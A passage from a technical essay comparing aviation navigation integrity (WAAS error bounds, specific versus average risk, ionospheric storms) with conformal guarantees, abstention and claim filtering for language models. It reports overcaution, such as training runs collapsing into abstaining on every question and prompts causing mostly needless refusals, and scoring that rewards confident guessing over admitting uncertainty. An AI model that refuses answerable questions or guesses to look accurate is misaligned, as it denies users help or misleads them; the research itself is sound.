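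The tests used Temporal Sequences, which has puzzles about when someone could have visited a place, and TriviaQA, which has short factual questions. The table shows results with the largest calibration sets, 3,200 and 800 questions. The expected match count is a version of the score that takes less computation. It uses a single prompt to get the number of matches and averages the possible replies, weighted by their probability. The log-probability score measures how likely the model was to produce that exact wording. The last column is the unflagged error rate divided by the answer rate.

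| Questions | Target | Score | Answer rate | Unflagged error rate | Error rate among answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temporal Sequences | 5% | Expected match count | 67% | 3.5% | 5% |
| Temporal Sequences | 5% | Log-probability | 39% | 3.8% | 10% |
| TriviaQA | 20% | Expected match count | 89% | 14.2% | 16% |
| TriviaQA | 10% | Expected match count | 35% | 7.1% | 20% |
| TriviaQA | 10% | Log-probability | 46% | 6.2% | 14% |

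All five settings met their targets. On Temporal Sequences, the model would have been wrong on about 12% of the puzzles if it had answered them all. Using the match score to decide when to abstain removed most of these errors but withheld a third of the answers. Log-probability did worse there because many answers were long, and the probability of any exact wording falls as an answer gets longer.

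If the model had answered every TriviaQA question, it would have been wrong on about 20% of them. With the expected match count and a 10% target, it answered about a third of the questions and still got about 20% of those wrong. The system met its target by answering fewer questions, with no sign that it chose them any better than chance. The test set had only 200 questions, so this second error rate is based on about 70 answers. The plain match count, which compares answers one pair at a time, abstained on every TriviaQA question at the same target. This suggests that more than 10% of the questions had a wrong answer that matched all ten samples, a kind of repeated error that semantic entropy also misses.

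Later methods, including *COIN* (2025) and *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026), bound the error rate among answers instead, as Geifman and El-Yaniv did. But this stricter guarantee cannot improve the score. None of the TriviaQA settings in the table reached a 10% error rate among answers, so a method that required that rate would have had to abstain even more, or would have failed.

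*Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* (2026) instead presents a method that outputs a set of answers and guarantees a minimum probability that at least one of them is correct. The user then has to work out which one.

### Withholding parts of an answer

If a biography contains twenty claims and two are false, abstaining would throw away the eighteen true ones. *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) presents a method that removes the doubtful claims and keeps the rest.

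GPT-4 writes an answer, splits it into separate claims, and then writes five alternative answers. Each claim's score is the number of alternatives that support it, and claims that score below a threshold are removed. Suppose a biography has five claims with scores of 5, 5, 4, 3 and 1, and the claim that scored 3 is false. The threshold has to be above 3 to remove it, which also removes the claim that scored 1, even if that one is true. For each calibration answer, the method finds the lowest threshold that removes every false claim. It then picks a threshold high enough for a share 1 − α of those answers, rounded up as in split conformal prediction. The probability that a new answer still contains any false claim is then at most α.

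Mohri and Hashimoto labelled 50 answers by hand from each of three collections. Only about a quarter of GPT-4's biographies were free of false claims. A filter that removed around half of the claims raised this share to about 80%. For questions that people had typed into Google, the share of fully correct answers rose from 78% to 93% when the filter removed about a quarter of the claims. For mathematics problems, it rose from 75% to about 90% when the filter removed a tenth. Each calibration used only 25 of the 50 answers, so the share of correct answers varied between calibration sets, with a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points.

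Removing claims works less well when they depend on each other. In one example, GPT-4 had to add i⁵, i⁻²⁵ and i⁴⁵, where i is the square root of −1. It got the middle term wrong, and therefore the total. The filtered answer kept only the two correct steps, so it was true but no longer answered the question. A later approach, coherent factuality, requires the remaining steps to follow from one another. This requires knowing which steps depend on which, and *Though Language Models Err While They Strive* (2026) points out that this information may be unavailable in practice.

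Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024), in *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, tried to keep more of each answer while filtering out unsupported claims. They used GPT-3.5's answers to about 4,900 medical questions. For a 90% chance that a filtered answer contained no unsupported claim, filtering with the original frequency score kept 24% of the claims on average, while a trained combination of four scores kept 39%.

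Their second method lets the probability vary. It aims to keep at least 70% of the claims in each answer and reports how likely the result is to be free of errors. For a question about the shingles vaccine, a 90% guarantee would have removed nearly everything, while a 63% guarantee kept almost the whole answer. Across the medical questions, the reported probabilities were between 50% and 85% and matched the measured frequencies well. This is the reverse of navigation, where the operation fixes the permitted risk and the protection level grows or shrinks to meet it. A pilot could not accept a system that always gave a position but sometimes put its chance of being within limits at 63%, though a reader who can check an answer elsewhere might find that useful.

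For biographies, Cherian and colleagues found the scores less informative and changed the guarantee to allow up to three false claims. This is like raising the alert limit, and they suggest it only for tasks where errors do little harm or are unavoidable.

All of these guarantees count an empty answer as correct. In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) therefore also measured how often filtering left anything, and how often what remained was enough to answer the question. They found that strict targets produced many empty answers. If 40 of 100 filtered answers are empty and 10 contain a false claim, the factuality score is 90%, but only 50 of the 60 non-empty answers (83%) are fully correct.

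The system gave the model a reference text, such as a Wikipedia page, so claims could also be scored by small models trained to judge whether a text supports a claim. These did as well as or better than large models prompted for their confidence, with less than a hundredth of the computation. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) changes how answers are produced, favouring whole answers whose claims all score well instead of deleting claims from a finished answer. At the same target, its answers were more useful than filtered ones, especially when the claims depended heavily on each other.

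### Who decides that an answer was wrong?

Navigation engineers check a receiver's errors against a surveyed position. Language model researchers often grade answers with a language model, because human graders are slow and expensive. In the medical tests by Cherian and colleagues, GPT-3.5 checked its own claims against reference answers, many of which were also written by a language model. The guarantee therefore limits how often GPT-3.5 would mark something in the filtered text as unsupported, which may differ from how often the text is false.

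Human labels have problems too. Mohri and Hashimoto did their own labelling because they had found extensive errors in earlier labels from crowd workers.

Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues include grader error in the bound. A wrong answer either gets marked wrong by the grader or slips past it, so

true error rate ≤ measured error rate + rate of wrong answers that the grader accepts.

They estimated the last term by checking 100 graded answers by hand for each collection. For TriviaQA, a simple rule accepted any answer containing at least half of the words in the reference answer. The rule made no mistakes, so they allowed for an expected grader error of 1/101, or about 1 percentage point. The same rule made 13 mistakes on Temporal Sequences, so they had Gemini compare each answer with the reference instead. Gemini made 4 mistakes, which raised the allowance to about 5 points. The true unflagged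 error rate on Temporal Sequences could therefore be as high as 8.5%, compared with the measured 3.5%, and the 5% target guarantees only a rate of 10% or less.

Grader errors can also make a system too cautious. Let *e* be the true error rate among the released answers, *m* the share of wrong answers that the grader accepts, and *r* the share of right answers that it marks wrong. The measured error rate is

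e(1 − m) + (1 − e)r.

*SCOPE* (2026) tested random label errors on a system that picks the better of two responses, with a target error rate of 10%. Flipping 5% of the calibration labels makes *m* and *r* both 5%, so the true error rate must be below 5.6% to keep the measured rate within 10%. When the researchers flipped 20% of the labels, many configurations answered almost nothing, as the formula predicts, because even a perfect system would have a measured error rate of 20%. The true error rate stayed below the target throughout.

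A grader that shares the model's mistakes is dangerous because it can make the error rate look too low. In the earlier two-model example, the second model repeated 31% of the first one's wrong answers. Suppose the second model graded the first without a reference answer, accepted the wrong answers they shared and made no other mistakes. A measured error rate of 10% would then mean a true rate of 14.5%, and more calibration data graded by the second model would not reveal the difference.

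One remedy is to let the grader abstain. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) sends a grading model's uncertain verdicts to a second mode of evaluation, withholds those that remain uncertain, and bounds the error rate among the rest. For mathematics, *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) uses the proof checker Lean. If the system finds no proof, it leaves the answer unresolved instead of marking it wrong, because the search may have missed one. Its error bound covers the whole process, including mistakes in translating the problem into Lean. Both methods need some correctly labelled cases to start with, so they reduce human grading but don't eliminate it.

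### Questions that nobody could answer

The methods described so far are used to withhold answers that may be wrong. A model should also decline questions that have no definite answer. For example, if a user asks how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram but doesn't say what the dog weighs, the model should ask for the weight.

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 collections that mix answerable questions with more than 35,000 unanswerable ones. Some of these lack necessary details, while others rest on a false premise, ask about events after the model's training, or have no known answer. The main measure was recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstained. It ranged from nearly perfect on one collection of unknowable facts to nearly zero on a medical collection with missing patient details. Larger models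 were hardly any better. Increasing Llama 3.1 from 8 billion to 405 billion parameters had almost no effect on recall, on average.

Models trained to reason step by step were worse at abstaining. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two of them with the ordinary models they were built from and found that the reasoning versions abstained 24% less on average. This was true even in mathematics, where the researchers had deleted information needed to solve the problems and the models often made up the missing numbers. Raising one model's reasoning limit from 512 to 4,096 tokens (word fragments) improved its accuracy on answerable problems but left its abstention unchanged or worse. OpenAI's o1 had mixed results in a similar test.

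The models often expressed doubt in their written reasoning but not in their final answers. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) also found that reasoning models have internal information about whether a problem is solvable but fail to act on it. A monitor could therefore look for doubt in the reasoning. But when Kirichenko and colleagues let their grader read the reasoning, the grader also flagged more answerable questions, partly because developers had trained one of the models to question its own work. A system prompt listing the situations that call for abstention raised recall with little increase in needless refusals.

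The models in these tests date from 2025 or earlier, so the figures may not describe current models. The grader, a small Llama model, was right only 88% of the time on a hand-checked sample, so small differences between models mean little. The drop from reasoning training is more convincing because it appeared across many collections. A separate comparison of successive training stages also found a similar drop after reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers.

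Extra thinking may not help with factual questions because the information available to the model limits how often it can be right. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) proves that this limit holds however much computation the model uses. If the model can get at most 40% of the questions right but answers 90% of them, it gets at least 50% of all questions wrong.

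### Why guessing pays

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* attributes hallucination partly to the way developers test models. Some errors arise earlier, when a model learns to predict text. The paper shows this for facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. If a model's probabilities match the frequencies in its training data, its error rate on these facts will be at least about as high as the share of them that appear in the data exactly once. If a fifth of the birthdays appear once, the model will get at least about 20% wrong. It could avoid these errors by saying that it doesn't know, but most tests discourage that.

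Suppose a test gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else. A guess with probability *p* of being right earns *p* points on average, and an abstention earns nothing, so guessing is better whenever there is any chance of being right. Of the ten widely used tests the paper examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth could give partial credit. A developer who wants a high ranking therefore has a reason to train models that guess.

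The proposed remedy is to choose a confidence level *t*, state it in the instructions, and subtract t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. The average score for an answer is then

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t).

Multiplying by 1 − t, which is positive, gives p(1 − t) − (1 − p)t = p − t. The average is above zero exactly when *p* is greater than *t*, so answering is worthwhile only when confidence exceeds *t*. The penalty for a wrong answer is 1 point at t = 0.5 and 9 points at t = 0.9. (The paper gives 2 points for t = 0.75, but the formula gives 3; a 2-point penalty corresponds to a confidence of two-thirds.) Answering only above *t* is Chow's rule on a different scale, with 1 − t as the penalty for abstaining. For a confidence of 99.99999%, the penalty for a wrong answer would be about 10 million points.

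Stating the threshold lets one model suit many uses, since the model can abstain more when the penalty is higher. It also makes the grading fair, because a model cannot be expected to account for a penalty it has not been given. Like Chow's rule, this approach works only if the model's estimate of *p* is accurate.

Version 1.1 of the index from *AA-Omniscience* (2025) subtracts 1 point per error, which corresponds to t = 0.5. The table shows what the same answers from two late-2026 models would score with a 9-point penalty, based on the rounded results given earlier and ignoring partly right answers.

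| Model | Answer rate | Error rate among answers | Score per 100 questions, 1-point penalty | Score, 9-point penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | About 90% | About 24% | 46 | About −130 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | About 64% | About 8% | 54 | About 14 |

Claude would come out ahead only if the penalty for a wrong answer were less than about half a point. With a 9-point penalty, it would have done better to abstain on every question. Either model might abstain more if the instructions stated the higher penalty, so the last column describes these answers, not the best the models could do.

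A test that reports only the share of right answers doesn't show how often a model answers wrongly instead of abstaining. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B both gave acceptable descriptions for 38.8% of the subjects they were asked about. Llama gave wrong descriptions for 30% and abstained on the rest, while Gemma gave wrong descriptions for 59%. Llama therefore answered 69% of the time and was wrong in 44% of those answers, while Gemma answered 97% of the time and was wrong in 60%.

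### Training models to abstain

Developers can build the same incentives into training. In reinforcement learning, a model tries many answers and training makes the highly rewarded ones more likely. A reward of 1 for right answers and 0 for everything else encourages guessing, and *KARL* (2026) confirms that models trained this way stop abstaining. Several earlier methods that reward abstention reduced wrong answers, but they also made the model answer substantially fewer questions correctly than it did with prompting alone.

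Training can even produce a model that never answers. Suppose the reward is 1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer, and the model initially gets 30% of the questions right. Answering everything earns an average of −0.4, and abstaining on everything earns 0. Abstaining only on the questions it would get wrong would earn more, but the model has to learn which ones those are, and abstaining on everything is easier to learn. Once it stops answering, it has no right answers to learn from. *KARL* calls this the abstention trap and shows a training run that quickly reached 100% abstention.

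*KARL*'s method adjusts the reward based on an estimate of what the model knows. On a set of search-engine questions, it cut the rate of wrong answers by 38.6% for a Llama model and 20.3% for a Qwen model, while slightly improving accuracy in both.

It is less clear that training teaches a model when to abstain. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) compared TruthRL, a training method that rewards abstention, with a confidence threshold applied to the original model. At the same answer rate, the trained model made fewer errors. But its advantage in telling right answers from wrong ones shrank with better confidence scores, and with the best score it disappeared on average. The remaining gain came from giving better answers. The paper therefore proposes training the model to answer well and using a separate threshold to decide when it should abstain.

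A separate threshold also lets a hospital and a quiz app use the same model with different limits, much as one receiver can serve operations with different alert limits. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) tested a separate selector with Qwen3-14B. On TriviaQA, the selector let the model answer more questions than an earlier calibrated filter did, with fewer errors among the answers, but the results did not show that it would work reliably on other datasets.

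Every abstention policy also withholds some answers that would have been right. In *KGHaluBench*, GPT-5-Mini and Claude Sonnet 4 each declined about half of the questions. The paper warns that this much abstention can make a model much less useful, and recommends that a model at least explain where to find reliable information when it declines.

*When Should LLMs Abstain?* (2026) tested prompts that make a model question its own answer, using eleven models and 817 questions about common misconceptions. With one of these prompts, the models answered 87.6% of the questions, and the share answered wrongly fell by 4.2 percentage points. If the models answered everything under the ordinary prompt and their remaining answers stayed the same, abstentions on the other 12.4% replaced 4.2 points of wrong answers and 8.2 points of right ones, so about two in three were needless. Under OpenAI's scoring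 rule, that exchange is worthwhile only if the penalty for an error is more than about 2 points, that is, when the user needs at least 66% confidence.

### The distance from aviation

Gemini 4 Carbon gave an unflagged wrong answer to about one question in 20, which is 250,000 times the limit of one in 5 million for an LPV-200 approach. Mohri and Hashimoto's filter allowed one biography in five to contain a false claim, which is a million times that limit. These ratios compare different things, and some of the differences overstate the gap while others understate it.

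An aircraft's landing approach involves many computed positions, so it is more comparable to a whole task than to a single question. Counting whole tasks makes the models look worse. To keep the total risk for a task that needs 20 answers to one in 5 million, a model could get each answer wrong only about once in 100 million times.

The models compare better when the severity of errors is taken into account. A height error of more than 35 metres near the ground can kill everyone on board, while most wrong answers to factual questions do little harm. But even if only one wrong answer in a thousand were that serious, Gemini would make a serious error on one in 20,000 questions, which is 250 times the limit for an approach.

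The aviation figure is a requirement supported by a safety case, while the figures for models are measured error rates. These methods could not show that a model met the aviation limit, even if it did. Checking 100 grades by hand and finding no mistakes still leaves an allowance of 1 percentage point for grader error, which alone is 50,000 times the risk permitted on an approach.

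## Does the guarantee hold for each user or only on average?

The error rates measured for language models are averages over many questions, and an average can stay low while some users get much worse results than others. Aviation doesn't allow this kind of averaging for landing guidance. Walter and colleagues explain that the WAAS limit of one failure in ten million applies at every place and time at which the system reports that it is available. A wide safety margin at one airport or time of day cannot make up for danger at another.

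Suppose the upper atmosphere is quiet for 99% of approaches and stormy for the rest. In this invented example, the risk is one in a billion when it is quiet and one in 200,000 when it is stormy. The average risk is about one in 20 million, half the limit. But a crew landing during such a storm faces 50 times the limit, so the system would fail the requirement.

### A hypothetical crowd of identical users

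A probability is hard to interpret for a single approach, because only one aircraft can be at a given point at a given moment and its surroundings determine much of its error. The WAAS panel therefore imagined a very large number of users in essentially identical conditions. They all share the repeatable part of the error, such as an antenna's bias, while random parts such as receiver noise differ between users. The risk of the approach is the fraction of these users whose error exceeds the protection level.

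Engineers then have to decide which conditions count as identical. If an error depended only on temperature, they could group users into narrow temperature ranges and require every range to meet the limit. But real errors depend on several things, and if nobody has noticed one of them, the same group will contain both high-risk and low-risk users.

Groups can also be too narrow, for example users whose receiver noise happens to be five standard deviations from zero in the worst possible direction. Walter and colleagues reject this kind of group because it doesn't correspond to anything users do or that anyone could practically measure.

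User behaviour also explains the panel's rule that designers may average a dangerous condition with safe ones only if it is both rare and unpredictable. If the condition is rare, the same user won't meet it repeatedly, and if it is unpredictable, nobody could have foreseen the violation. Signal reflections that recur daily may be neither rare nor unpredictable, because a pilot who lands at the same hour each day could meet them every time.

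### Two aircraft under the same sky

Two users at the same place and time can also face different risks. In the panel's lost-satellite example, the same 25-metre range error shifts the calculated height by 4 metres for an aircraft using eight satellites and by 50 metres for one that has lost a satellite, yet both appear fit to fly the approach. WAAS can't treat them differently, because only the receiver has information about which satellites it is using.

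Walter and colleagues repeated this test with 3,724 satellite geometries. In each, they gave one satellite a range error large enough to shift the height by 50 metres after other satellites were lost. With all satellites in use, every height error was within its protection level, so the system appeared safe. With the reduced sets, the same range errors produced obviously unsafe results. The test was pessimistic, however, because it put each error on the most sensitive satellite.

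### The case for averaging

Pullen and colleagues call the aviation standard specific risk. They define it as the probability of an unsafe outcome, assuming every credible bad condition that someone could have known about is present. Average risk instead weights each unknown condition by its probability. They argue average risk would suit most users outside aviation better.

They object to specific risk mainly because it restricts service. In the system they describe, an airport ground station broadcasts corrections to nearby aircraft. An extreme disturbance in the upper atmosphere could cause a 40-metre error, but the necessary combination of events almost certainly has a probability below one in 10 billion per approach. The station must nevertheless withhold service whenever the worst case for the current satellites would exceed 28 metres. For Newark airport, this meant at least doubling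 one of the broadcast error allowances for most of the day. WAAS has a similar policy. According to *WAAS and the Ionosphere*, engineers set its allowances for poorly sampled disturbances from the largest errors in historical data.

Specific risk also mixes the probability of harm with aviation's level of caution, so a ferry company can't easily adapt a bound designed for airliners to its own level of caution. With average risk, the company could calculate the probability first and then decide how much risk to accept. Pullen and colleagues also point out that worst-case analysis concentrates on errors just beyond the limit, because these are the hardest to detect, and treats them as no less dangerous than errors ten times as large.

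They estimate from the WAAS service record that average-risk users could divide vertical protection levels by 4.0 and horizontal ones by 2.5. At the worst location in the contiguous United States, typical horizontal levels would shrink from 15 to 20 metres to 6 to 8 metres. For a boat entering a marina, reducing the bound from 18 to 7 metres would cut the area that must be clear of obstacles by 85%. Smaller bounds would also improve availability. In one example, a user whose satellites were good enough 98.5% of the time would have service more than 99.9% of the time.

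Pullen and colleagues call these factors preliminary and say the full safety analysis would need redoing. The factors come from comparing protection levels with the largest errors on record, and the horizontal one leaves out a 12-metre error in Cleveland that Pullen's team thought was spurious. A bound that is right on average over all voyages could also be much too small during a severe solar storm. A captain who has seen a storm forecast would need the risk for that day, not the average over several years.

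### Conformal coverage is an average

Standard conformal prediction guarantees marginal coverage, which is a form of average risk. Suppose 90% of questions are easy and 10% are hard, and a system's prediction sets miss the right answer for 1% of the easy questions and 41% of the hard ones. Out of 1,000 questions, the sets miss the answer to 9 easy ones and 41 hard ones. The average miss rate is 5%, so the system meets a 95% coverage target.

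*The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) describes a doctor who predicts a range for how much a drug will lower each patient's blood pressure. The ranges could be right for 95% of patients overall but for none of those under 25, as long as they were right often enough for older patients.

Limiting the average miss rate does limit how many people can be badly served. If more than a tenth of patients had a miss rate above 50%, they alone would push the average above 5%. *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* (Colombo, 2026) states the general rule that, if α is the permitted average miss rate, at most a share δ of inputs can have coverage below 1 − α/δ. With α at 5%, one input in twenty can still have no coverage.

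A tighter limit is possible if someone knows V, the variance of coverage between inputs. For all but a share δ of inputs, coverage is then at least

1 − α − √(V(1 − δ)/δ).

In the example with easy and hard questions, V is 0.0144. When δ is 10%, the limit is 59%, which is exactly the coverage for the hard questions.

V is hard to measure, though, because most inputs occur only once. Colombo estimates coverage at each input from its nearest neighbours. For a dataset of about 2,000 US communities, the paper's rule uses about five neighbours. If coverage were 95% everywhere, chance alone would give these estimates a variance of about 0.0095. The reported values are between 0.007 and 0.010, so they don't show whether coverage really varied.

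### Why a guarantee for every input is impossible

Ideally, conditional coverage would be at least 1 − α for each input, whatever the data are like. In *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, Vovk (2012) proved a version of Lei and Wasserman's result that no useful method can provide this when inputs never repeat exactly. If the answer is a number, a method with this guarantee must give infinitely long intervals most of the time. If the answer is one of ten labels and α is 5%, the method's sets must contain at least 9.5 labels on average.

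The proof compares two worlds that would almost certainly produce the same calibration data. Suppose a method calibrated on 1,000 cases gives short intervals in some region of inputs. Choose a part of that region so small that only one input in a million falls inside it. There is a 99.9% chance that none of the 1,000 cases comes from there. Now imagine a second world that differs only in that part, where the right answers are spread over an enormous range. The calibration data would almost certainly be unchanged, so the method would still give short intervals there, and nearly all of them would miss. A guarantee that holds in every possible world must also hold in the second one, so the method can't give short intervals there in either world.

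The result doesn't apply if the designer makes assumptions about the data. Vovk notes that useful intervals with conditional coverage exist if the errors are Gaussian and the relationship is linear. Navigation engineers rely on similar assumptions. Their knowledge of clocks, orbits and the atmosphere lets them make claims about moments they haven't sampled, which is why aviation can set a requirement for each landing approach.

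Barber and colleagues considered a weaker guarantee of 95% coverage for every group that makes up at least 10% of the population, whatever its members have in common. Any method with 99.5% average coverage provides this, because even if all its misses fell in one such group, they would affect at most 5% of it. They proved that no method with this guarantee can produce essentially shorter intervals on average. To get a miss rate of one in 10 million in every group that makes up at least a thousandth of the population, the average miss rate would have to be one in 10 billion, and split conformal prediction would need about 10 billion calibration cases to achieve it.

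### Guarantees for chosen groups

Guarantees are possible for a limited number of groups chosen in advance. The simplest way to provide them is to compute a separate threshold for each group from its own calibration cases. Vovk tested this on 4,601 emails, some of them spam, with a target miss rate of 5%. With one threshold for all emails, the sets missed the right label for 3.64% of genuine emails and 9.06% of spam, averaged over eight random splits of the data. With separate thresholds for genuine emails and spam, the rates were 5.10% and 5.15%.

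The true label is unknown when a message arrives, so the method compares each candidate label's score only with the scores of calibration messages that have that label. Designers can also set different targets for different labels, which is useful because losing a genuine email does more harm than letting some spam through.

Group-wise calibration needs a lot of data. Vovk suggests keeping at least about 100 cases in a typical group. With 100 cases and a 95% target, a group's coverage still has a standard deviation of about 2 percentage points across calibration sets. Ten yes-or-no attributes, such as whether a patient smokes, define 1,024 groups. These would need over 100,000 cases even if the cases were spread evenly across the groups, which they rarely are.

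*Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees* (Gibbs, Cherian and Candès, 2023) reduces the calibration data needed by letting groups overlap. Each group has an adjustment to the threshold, and the method fits all the adjustments together. A woman over 65 with diabetes would get the adjustments for women, people over 65 and people with diabetes, so the method doesn't need a calibration set of patients with all three characteristics. The guarantee covers each of the three groups but not their intersection, unless the designer adds it as a fourth group.

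For a group that makes up a share p of the population, coverage is at least 1 − α and at most

1 − α + g / ((n + 1)p),

where g is the number of groups and n the number of calibration cases. The last term limits how overcautious the sets can be. With 5 groups, 999 cases and a group that makes up 20% of the population, it is 2.5 percentage points. With 20 groups and a group of 5%, it is 40 points, so a method with a 90% target could end up including every answer for that group. Bringing the term back to 2.5 points would take about 16,000 cases. A randomized version of the method gives exact coverage for any n, but only on average over calibration sets. For a single calibration set, *Kandinsky Conformal Prediction* (2025) gives a bound on the coverage error of a related method that doubles when a group is half as large.

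Gibbs and colleagues predicted violent crime rates in the same collection of US communities, with 650 calibration cases and a 90% target. Standard conformal prediction met the target overall but missed it when they gave more weight to communities with larger shares of particular racial groups. Their method met it under all of these weightings.

They had not asked for equal coverage by age or income, and coverage was too low in older communities and too high in wealthy ones. The method accurately estimated these deviations, so a user could find the groups with low coverage and add them to the list of groups to protect. But someone has to choose beforehand what to protect, and *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) notes that this requires precise knowledge of the differences to expect. Any group left off the list may get only the average guarantee, just as a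 receiver may have no protection from a fault missing from its threat model.

### How abstention can widen gaps

Abstaining on uncertain questions usually lowers the average error rate, but it can raise the rate for some groups. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) tested image and text classifiers on five data sets. As the models abstained more, average accuracy on the answered cases rose, but the gaps between groups often widened, and accuracy fell for some groups.

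This can happen when a model relies on a misleading clue. A model that recognizes water birds partly by the water behind them may be confidently wrong about a water bird photographed on land. Raising the confidence threshold then removes correct answers with low confidence and leaves wrong ones with high confidence.

Suppose a minority group makes up 10% of the population. The model's confidence counts as positive when the model is right and negative when it is wrong. In each group, this signed confidence follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the model answers only if the value is above 1 or below -1.

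| | Majority | Minority |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy if the model answers everything | 90% | 40% |
| Answer rate with the threshold | 62% | 33% |
| Accuracy among answers | 98% | 32% |

Overall accuracy rises from 85% to 94%, but the minority's answers become less accurate than before, and the minority gets about half as many answers per question as the majority. A report that gave only the average would show a clear success and leave out both problems.

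A separate threshold for each group would not solve this, because the model is less accurate on the minority group when it is more confident. The model itself has to improve. When Jones and colleagues trained models to be about equally accurate for every group before any abstention, abstaining helped all the groups. *Selective Regression Under Fairness Criteria* (Shah, Bu and colleagues, 2022) later showed that abstention can also make numerical predictions worse for a minority group.

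Equal coverage doesn't guarantee equal benefit. In *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact* (2024), Cresswell and colleagues gave people prediction sets to help them make decisions. The results differed more between groups when the sets had equal coverage for each group than when they had only average coverage. This is probably because groups that are harder to predict need larger sets to reach the same coverage, and larger sets are less helpful. Aviation has a similar inequality, since its rules require the same safety everywhere but allow service to be available less often in some places.

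### Which standard suits which use?

An average guarantee is enough when one person or organization bears all the errors and can offset one against another. For example, if a company uses a model to sort its own invoices, its costs depend on the total number of mistakes. Requiring the same error rate for every type of invoice would make the model abstain more, for little benefit.

When an AI system recommends drug doses, accurate doses for adults don't help a child who gets the wrong one. The system has the patient's age before it answers, so under the WAAS panel's rule, its designers could not average the risk to children with the risk to adults. Medical systems therefore need guarantees that hold at least within each group of patients, with groups defined by characteristics that are known in advance and likely to affect the error rate.

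The rule also applies to weaknesses that are rare overall but common for particular people. Frequent mistakes in Welsh barely change a chatbot's average error rate, but a Welsh speaker may run into the problem with every question. That may be tolerable for casual trivia if the developer publishes the error rate for each language, but for advice about benefits or medicines, the chatbot should either meet its target in Welsh or decline to answer in Welsh.

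Camera-based landing needs the strictest standard. Designers could average over random noise in the camera's sensor, but not over low sun behind a particular runway, because that is predictable from the date and time. Conformal prediction can't guarantee safety for every possible image, so the safety case would also need physical assumptions about how the camera and the network behave between tested conditions.

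Group-wise calibration can at least reveal when a group has too little data. Suppose a hospital has 2,000 calibration cases, of which 40 are children, and wants a miss rate of at most 1% in each age group. Split conformal prediction needs at least 99 cases in a group to meet that limit without including every possible answer in each prediction set. With only 40 cases, the system would therefore abstain on every child. The hospital would have to label at least 59 more children's cases before the system could give useful answers for children. A single threshold for all ages would let the system answer for children immediately, but the 1% limit would hold only on average across all patients.

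## What happens when conditions change or someone attacks?

The guarantees described so far, including those for separate groups of users, assume that new cases resemble the calibration cases or that the threat model covers them. Either assumption can fail while a system is in use, and storms in the upper atmosphere are a well-documented natural cause.

### When the ionosphere stops being smooth

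The ionosphere, a layer of the upper atmosphere that contains charged particles, delays satellite signals. On a quiet day the delay changes smoothly from place to place. WAAS measures the delay at its reference stations, fits a plane to the measurements around each point of a fixed grid, and broadcasts the estimated delay at that point with a bound on the error.

A solar eruption can create dense patches in the ionosphere that no planar model fits. Walter and colleagues report delays that changed by as much as 4 metres a minute. A receiver may keep using a correction for ten minutes, so the bound also has to cover changes after the broadcast. The stations also sample only part of the ionosphere at any time, according to NASA, so a patch can lie between the measurements.

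*WAAS and the Ionosphere* gives the variance behind the bound as a sum of two terms:

σ² = σ²(sampled) + σ²(undersampled)

The first term comes from the fit, and the second is the allowance for poorly sampled disturbances, which WAAS looks up in a table based on past storms. This allowance is larger where the measurements are sparse or lie mostly to one side of the grid point. WAAS also computes a chi-squared statistic for each fit, much as a receiver does for its ranges. If the statistic is too large, WAAS stops supporting vertical guidance around that point.

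WAAS had been in service for less than four months when two solar eruptions disturbed the ionosphere in late October 2003. According to the FAA, WAAS provided no vertical guidance anywhere in its service area for about 15 hours from 29 October, and for another 11.3 hours from the evening of 30 October. At many locations the 95% error jumped to 15 metres, and some had spikes of over 50 metres. WAAS's enlarged error bounds still covered the actual errors throughout the area, and no monitoring site recorded misleading information that quarter. Horizontal guidance with a 556-metre limit remained available throughout the disturbance.

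Crews lost the service during these periods because the protection level, the system's bound on the vertical error, exceeded its 50-metre limit, which is how the system is supposed to work. The US weather agency NOAA described this in its assessment of the storms as the vertical error exceeding the limit, which makes it sound like an integrity failure.

But the storms revealed a gap in the threat model. On the night of 30 October, a compact patch of dense plasma lingered over northern Florida. Nobody had seen a compact patch of that size at night before. The WAAS stations detected it, but they could have missed it for some time if it had been slightly further southwest.

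Engineers responded by adding an Extreme Storm Detector, which entered service in 2007. If the disturbance stays extreme for an hour, WAAS raises the bound on the ionospheric error to 45 metres at every grid point for at least eight hours. This shuts down vertical guidance everywhere, even where local measurements look normal, to protect users from disturbed patches of ionosphere that no station has sampled.

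*DR 158* (Wanner, 2024), an FAA technical report, describes how the detector tripped on 10 May 2024. In the contiguous United States, 1,921 airports lost satellite approaches with vertical guidance for about 15 hours. At Boston, the protection level, which is the ordinary error bound, rose from 37.5 to 70.9 metres within ten minutes. This ended the service there nearly two hours before the detector began its one-hour confirmation period. FAA's *SatNav News* (2024) notes that LNAV, a basic type of approach that tolerates larger errors and doesn't require a WAAS receiver, remains available when the detector trips.

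### Reweighting the calibration cases

Conformal methods can also adjust to change if someone knows how the new cases differ from the old ones. The simplest situation is covariate shift, in which the mix of inputs changes but the relationship between inputs and right answers does not. In *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019), Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues give each calibration case a weight:

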